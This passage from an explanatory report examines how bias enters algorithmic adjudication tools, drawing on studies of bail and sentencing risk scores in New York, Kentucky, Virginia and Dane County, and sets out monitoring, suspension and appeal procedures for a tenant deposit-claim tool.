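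Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), Steging and Zbiegień compare five ways to handle Pennsylvania defendants whom judges had denied bail, and consider whether each is legally legitimate. A more cautious approach is to report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes how to find every combination of accuracy and fairness that the incomplete data allow, and how to test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

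### Convictions that reflect earlier discrimination

Some facts are legally relevant and accurately recorded but still carry the effects of discrimination. If police searched one group more often, its members will have more convictions than other people who behaved in the same way.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, give a formula for how this affects a score that adds up weighted inputs:

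difference in score = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

Each β is the weight on an input, such as the number of prior convictions. Each Γ is the difference in that input between members of the two groups who have the same true risk. If defendants in group B average 0.5 more convictions than equally risky defendants in group A, and each conviction adds 4 points, convictions alone make B's scores 2 points higher on average.

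A developer who knows Γ can subtract it from the inputs for B and retrain the model. That removes the difference, but it requires using group membership explicitly, which could count as disparate treatment. Arnold and colleagues call the legal standing of such a tool unclear. The developer also cannot make this correction where the law fixes the weight of a conviction, as sentencing rules often do.

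Discrimination can change people's circumstances as well as their records. Someone who is repeatedly refused work because of discrimination may be unable to afford the journey to court, and so may be more likely to miss a hearing. In that case, a higher risk score is correct. Lowering the score would hide the risk without reducing it, but the court could reduce it by paying the person's fare.

### An unfair law, applied correctly

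The difference between 50% and 35% in the deposit example could have a third explanation. Suppose a statute lets landlords keep the deposit of any tenant without a written lease. The rule defeats 150 claims from B that would otherwise succeed, and none from A. In that case, the adjudicators decided every claim as the law required.

A paired test wouldn't detect a problem, because the statute would treat a tenant from A without a lease the same way. Independent adjudicators would refuse the same 150 claims. If the developer equalised the success rates anyway, landlords could appeal against the extra awards and would probably win.

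No change to the tool can properly solve this, because only a legislature or a higher court can change the rule. But the agency can run the claims through the tool with and without the rule, and publish how many tenants from each group lose because of it.

### Small groups that an average hides

A tool can treat two groups equally on average while treating people within them very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A tool that approves only Black men and white women approves half of each race and half of each sex, yet it refuses every Black woman and every white man.

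*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which reweighting, adversarial training and adjusting a model's results often met the standard for single traits but violated it for combinations of traits.

Checking every combination of traits is difficult because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup can be computationally intractable, although ordinary learning methods often do it well enough. In their method, one model repeatedly searches for the subgroup with the largest violation, and another retrains each time with a penalty for that violation. Tests on data about 1,994 US communities, with 18 mostly racial measures, produced models that were much fairer to subgroups and still useful for predicting crime. The researchers measured these results on the training data,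 so performance on new cases could be worse.

Very small subgroups are harder to protect. The method multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population, so a gap of 50 percentage points that affects 1% of people counts as only half a point. Small samples also make success rates uncertain. If a subgroup has 20 deposit claims and 10 succeed, the margin of error on its success rate is about 22 percentage points either way.

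A developer also cannot protect every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people a tool misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, and only a perfect tool would be fair to them. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which combinations of characteristics matter.

### Evidence from randomly assigned judges

Outside evidence can sometimes show how much of a gap is due to discrimination. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found such evidence in the way New York City assigns judges. They studied 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 268 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

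This gap could reflect discrimination or a real difference in misconduct, which here means missing a court date or being arrested again. Comparing the misconduct of released defendants can't show which it is, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released.

But the city rotates judges between shifts, so whether a defendant gets a strict judge or a lenient one is close to random. The researchers used this in four steps:

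1. They calculated the share of each race that each judge released, and how many of those released committed misconduct.
2. They compared strict judges with lenient ones. Misconduct tended to rise with leniency, as one would expect if lenient judges release riskier people.
3. They extended this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. That judge's misconduct rate would equal the average risk of all defendants, which they put at about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants.
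4. They used these averages to estimate how often judges released people of each race who posed the same risk.

For people who would not commit misconduct, the fourth step uses the formula

release rate = share of all defendants released without misconduct / (1 − average risk)

The study's citywide averages, before any adjustment for court and period, give

White defendants: 0.563 / 0.654 ≈ 86%

Black defendants: 0.464 / 0.564 ≈ 82%

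A similar calculation for people who would commit misconduct gives release rates of 59% and 53%. Judges therefore released white defendants more often in both categories.

With the adjustments, Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 of the 6.8 percentage points (62%) to unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct, and the other 2.6 points to the difference in average risk. Neither the "what you see is what you get" assumption nor the "we're all equal" assumption was correct in this case.

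The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on how the third step extends the trend. Using two other ways of extending it, the researchers attribute 5.4 points to unequal treatment. Without extending it, using only what happened under judges who released about 90% of defendants, they could still place the figure between 4 and 7 points. Given the estimated average risk for white defendants, the figure would be zero only if the average risk for Black defendants were about 52%.

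Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could have contributed to the difference in measured risk. Their method separates the judges' discrimination from that difference, but it can't measure how much of the difference was caused by policing.

In their later work on algorithms, Arnold and colleagues used the same approach to test risk scores. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting the inputs removed this gap. The corrected model also had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, because it accounted for the defendants whose outcomes were missing.

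### Deciding old claims again

The bail method needs a later outcome that shows who was risky. Nothing that happens after a deposit claim proves that the tenant deserved to win. Randomly assigning claims to adjudicators could show that some refuse B's claims more often than others do, but not how many refusals were wrong. To estimate that number, the agency needs independent adjudicators to re-decide a sample of claims blind, as suggested earlier.

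These adjudicators don't have to be perfect. Suppose they wrongly uphold 5% of bad claims and wrongly refuse 10% of good ones. Out of 100 previously refused claims from each group, they would uphold about this many:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced world | 5 | 25 |
| Accurate world | 5 | 5 |

The difference between the groups tells the two worlds apart, even though some individual decisions are wrong. A sample of this size is less useful for calculating an exact correction. If perfect adjudicators upheld 23 of B's 100 claims, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, so the true number of wrongly refused claims could be from about 100 to 200.

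Re-decided cases can also help to correct the rest of the record. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method that can use a small set of cases with both the original label and an unbiased one to estimate how often labels are biased. Re-deciding some cases is probably a better use of money than gathering more old decisions. In experiments with deliberately altered labels, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias damaged fairness considerably more than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group.

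The new adjudicators still depend on what is in the file. If a landlord invented damage and the tenant had no photographs, the new adjudicators may repeat the original mistake even without prejudice. They also can't decide claims that tenants expected to lose and so never filed. The agency would have to survey tenants to find those claims.

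## Human review and the comparison with human judges

Many institutions treat human review as their main safeguard against a biased tool. The American Arbitration Association, for instance, has an arbitrator sign every award that its software drafts. The field evidence in this section, which comes from US courts that give judges risk scores, suggests that judges often overrule a tool without reliably narrowing the gaps between groups.

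### What one reviewer can see

Suppose an adjudicator has to approve each decision made by the deposit tool, the one that matches the record. The tool refuses 650 claims from B, and 500 of those refusals are right. An adjudicator who reads 20 of them will see about 15 correct refusals and 5 wrong ones. The adjudicator can't tell from any single file that the tool refuses good claims only when they come from B.

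If the adjudicator has no prejudice but has time to re-examine only one refusal in five, review will restore about 30 of the 150 good claims, and B's success rate will rise from 35% to 38%. If the adjudicator's own past decisions helped train the tool, review may restore none, because the adjudicator would probably refuse the same claims.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied more than 130,000 Kentucky bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Court staff scored each defendant with a checklist and told a judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law left the scoring unchanged but added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

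A judge could reject the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points. Before the law, judges had treated the two groups similarly at these risk levels.

If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because a larger share of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so an audit of the recommendations alone would have missed about two-thirds of it.

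Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright's analysis allowed judges to vary in how they responded to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and lost statistical significance. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less for all defendants. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less.

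Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less protection from public criticism if someone they released committed a crime. But the pattern also loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so this is only one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, an agency that checked each judge separately would have found little wrong.

### Sentencing in Virginia

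Virginia's judges used their discretion partly to protect a group that the state's risk score disadvantaged. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined the score, which Virginia introduced in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The state set the cut-off so that the score would recommend an alternative to the usual jail or prison term, such as probation, for the lowest-risk quarter. Judges followed only 44% of these recommendations.

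The score still influenced the judges. Defendants just on the low-risk side of the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just on the other side. But overall incarceration for these offences did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did.

Young people got high scores because age predicts reoffending well. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points, because judges often spared young people with high scores. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, incarceration would have fallen overall but sentences for young people would have increased.

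When the score did not recommend an alternative sentence, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant one to a Black defendant than to a white defendant with a similar score and guideline sentence. Racial gaps did not measurably change statewide, although Stevenson and Doleac could not rule out a 12% relative increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. The gaps widened in the courts where the score had the most influence.

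### The Dane County trial

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the changes. Dane County, Wisconsin, instead ran a randomised trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Court staff calculated a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

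Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the first 1,891 cases. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

| Recommendation based on the score | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release on a promise | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The recommendation moved some decisions in each direction, but the totals barely changed. It did not make judges significantly better at identifying who would miss court or commit a new crime. They also did not become better at overruling the recommendation when it was wrong.

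Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences, but the early data could not have shown a moderate one. By their counts, white arrestees were 3.9 percentage points more likely than non-white arrestees to avoid cash bail when the judge had no score, and 1.3 points more likely when the judge had one. The margin of error on the change in this gap is about 8 points.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Showing judges the score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations, but had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues think the score probably separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly. They also estimate that the choice of bail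 affected the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. The trial is therefore reassuring about this score, but it provides little evidence about whether judges would catch bias in a more influential tool.

### From scores to drafts

Lawyers often worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review risk scores in *Man and Machine* and find no evidence of this bias among judges. They cite a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the risk score's influence declined over time.

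A draft decision may influence a reviewer more than a score does. A judge can ignore a score without extra work, but an arbitrator who disagrees with a draft has to rewrite its reasoning. The draft also determines which facts the arbitrator reads first. The evidence on scores is therefore a poor guide to how arbitrators will treat drafts.

An institution can test its reviewers with old claims that independent adjudicators have already re-decided, randomly giving each reviewer a correct draft, a draft with a planted error or no draft. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch, counted separately for each group of claimants, would show how well review protects claimants from errors in the drafts. If reviewers miss many errors, the institution could require them to record a provisional decision before opening the draft, as California prosecutors do before they see an unredacted file.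 That extra step would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

Reviewers also differ in skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe evidence from 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although these addresses are weak predictors of misconduct. An agency that tracked its reviewers' results could let the better ones handle disputed recommendations.

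### Could a biased tool still beat the judges?

A tool that has inherited prejudice from adjudicators' decisions may still be fairer than the adjudicators. Suppose that adjudicators wrongly refuse 30% of B's 500 valid deposit claims and an improved tool wrongly refuses 15%. The tool is biased, but an agency that rejected it for that reason would leave 75 more tenants without money they were owed.

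In some places, human judges are a low standard to compare AI tools against. Arnold and colleagues found that well over half of the racial gap in release rates in New York City came from unequal treatment of equally risky defendants. Posner and Saran's experiments also showed that federal judges responded to legally irrelevant sympathy.

The best-known argument for replacing judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of New York bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the researchers trained a model to predict what they called crime, which was mainly missed court dates. Like Arnold and colleagues, they used the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

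In the simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% without increasing the number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

The judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and were too strict with low-risk people facing serious charges. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants.

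Even a model trained to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges. Copying an average judge removes some of the inconsistency between decisions, as the deposit forecasts did with a cut-off of 0.5. But if adjudicators consistently refuse a recognisable kind of good claim, a tool that imitates them will refuse it too.

### Objections to the New York simulation

Stevenson and Doleac argue that such simulations can count deliberate leniency as a prediction error. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that jail would do more harm. This objection is weaker for New York, where judges were supposed to consider only risk. The results also held up when the researchers allowed for judges' sympathy towards defendants with jobs or families. Stevenson and Doleac still expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions.

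Rambachan's later analysis of the same data supports a narrower use of algorithms. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions where such mistakes occurred gave better results, but whether to replace every decision depended on how one weighed release against misconduct.

The simulation also assumes that the model makes the decision. In Virginia and Dane County, judges still made the decisions, and the predicted gains did not appear. A model researchers built for one city may also be much better than the tool a court buys. When Ben-Michael and colleagues compared Dane County's judges with the score alone, they found that following the score's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, most clearly for non-white arrestees. Llama 3, an open language model given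 the same facts, was also harsher than the judges.

Part of this result may come from the cut-off. The system recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without the score imposed it in 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more false positives even if a tool ranks people by risk as well as a judge does. Before rejecting a tool on such evidence, a court should compare the tool with its own judges at the same rate of cash bail.

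### The argument for AI judges, and the replies

Some people now support using AI judges for more than bail decisions. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) describes an article on Inforrm's Blog in which Zoe McCallum argues that an AI knows the law thoroughly, doesn't let the time of day affect its judgment, and is far less biased than humans. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, make the more limited proposal that parties be allowed to choose an AI arbitrator by contract, because arbitration already lets people set their own standards of fairness. They also want researchers to compare the AI's decisions with those of human arbitrators.

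Downes replies that people sense differences between cases that they can't put into words. Sometimes they do, but an adjudicator's unexplained impression may be a useful clue or a prejudice. The bail judges who overreacted to out-of-state addresses did so despite having extra information.

More seriously, one tool repeats the same error in every case. Suppose that each human adjudicator wrongly refuses 30% of B's good claims at random, and that every refused tenant can appeal to a different adjudicator. The chance of losing twice is 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, so 45 tenants lose after appeal instead of 150. If the same tool decides the appeals, all 150 lose again.

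Human appeals protect far fewer people if most don't use them. If one in five of the 150 tenants appeals, about 21 of those 30 will win, which leaves 129 tenants without their money. A second adjudicator may also share the first one's prejudice. A developer who finds a tool's error can correct it for every later case, while retraining hundreds of adjudicators is slow and may not work.

Critics also point out that parties can't question software. Stevenson and Doleac note that defendants can't understand or contest scores from secret commercial tools, and that courts have done little to restrict these tools despite challenges such as *State v. Loomis* (2016) in Wisconsin. This is a strong objection to secret tools, but parties usually can't question a judge about hidden motives either, and with an open tool someone can at least rerun the case.

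All of this favours using the agency's own claims to compare adjudicators alone, the tool alone and adjudicators who use the tool. The last group should be included because good results for the tool alone don't guarantee better decisions when people use it.

### What to monitor after launch

Missing records limited what researchers could learn in Kentucky. The court data didn't show which cases included a discussion of the risk level, so Albright had to estimate how often judges had heard it before the law changed. For each claim, an agency should log:

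- the version of the model, its instructions and any documents it retrieved
- the tool's recommendation or draft, stored before anyone edits it
- the reviewer, the time spent, the final decision and the reason for any change
- settlements, withdrawals, challenges and their results
- each party's group, in a separate file that only auditors can open

This kind of logging is practical on a large scale. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* compared recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023.

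The agency should also send a random tenth of claims to adjudicators who never see the tool's output. Dane County's use of case numbers shows how easily a court can do this. Without this comparison, an agency can't tell whether the tool causes a gap or the gap would exist anyway. Amsterdam may have created this problem for itself in its welfare pilot.

| Check | When |
|---|---|
| Paired test on a fixed set of claims | Before any change to the model or its instructions |
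| Success rates by group, for recommendations and for final decisions | Every quarter |
| Share of recommendations that reviewers change, by group and direction | Every quarter |
| Blind re-decision of a random sample | Every year, and after a quarterly warning |

### How many cases reveal a 5-point gap

Suppose that the true success rates are 50% for A and 45% for B. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the agency needs this many claims from each group:

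n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. An agency that receives 200 claims a month from each group would need about eight months to collect enough. With 1,000 claims from each group, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 61%.

Collecting enough claims takes longer when one group is small. If B brings one claim in ten, the agency needs about 860 claims from B and 7,770 from A, nearly three times the total needed when the groups are equal in size. With equal groups, detecting a gap of 10 points would require only about 385 claims from each.

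Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests a new batch of claims every month and there is no real gap, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. With four checks a year, raising the threshold for z from 1.96 to 2.5 keeps the yearly risk at about 5%. Each quarterly check would then need about 2,220 claims from each group. An agency with fewer claims should combine several quarters.

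Paired tests need fewer cases because both versions of a claim have the same merits. If changing the tenant's group alters the decision in a tenth of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point bias. But paired tests miss bias that works through proxies for the group, so they can't replace the quarterly comparison.

### When to suspend the tool

The agency should set its limits before launch, when nobody yet has a result to defend. A gap in success rates should trigger an investigation, since the groups may have brought different claims. Suspension should follow if:

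1. a paired test finds a statistically significant bias above a set limit, such as 1 percentage point, against either group;
2. blind re-decisions show that the tool wrongly refuses significantly more of one group's good claims, by at least 5 percentage points;
3. the supplier changes the model before the agency has tested the new version;
4. the log has gaps that prevent these checks.

For the second limit, the agency should compare the tool with adjudicators working alone. If the adjudicators treat B just as badly, suspending the tool won't help B, and the agency has to correct both.

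Suspending the tool protects only future claimants. The agency should also identify every claim the faulty version influenced since its last satisfactory test. Adjudicators who haven't seen the tool's output should then decide the refused claims again. If the bias favoured tenants, landlords who lost should also be able to have their cases decided again.

### How a losing party can contest the tool's influence

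A party can't object to a tool without knowing that the agency used one. The decision letter should name the tool and its version and explain what it contributed. On request, the party should receive the tool's recommendation or draft and a record of what the reviewer changed.

The party could then point out a factual mistake, or ask the agency to rerun the file several times with the parties' groups changed. Reruns prove little about a single claim, because the tool's answers vary by chance and proxies for those groups stay the same. A party therefore shouldn't have to prove that the tool was biased to get a new decision. A tenant who gives a plausible reason to think the result is wrong should get a fresh decision from an adjudicator who has seen neither the draft nor the first outcome.

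Only people who ask for a review will benefit from it. If a tenth of B's 650 refused tenants challenged their results and the new adjudicators were always right, about 15 of the 150 wrongly refused tenants would recover their deposits. When challenges from one group succeed unusually often, the agency should re-decide similar claims from tenants who did not challenge theirs.
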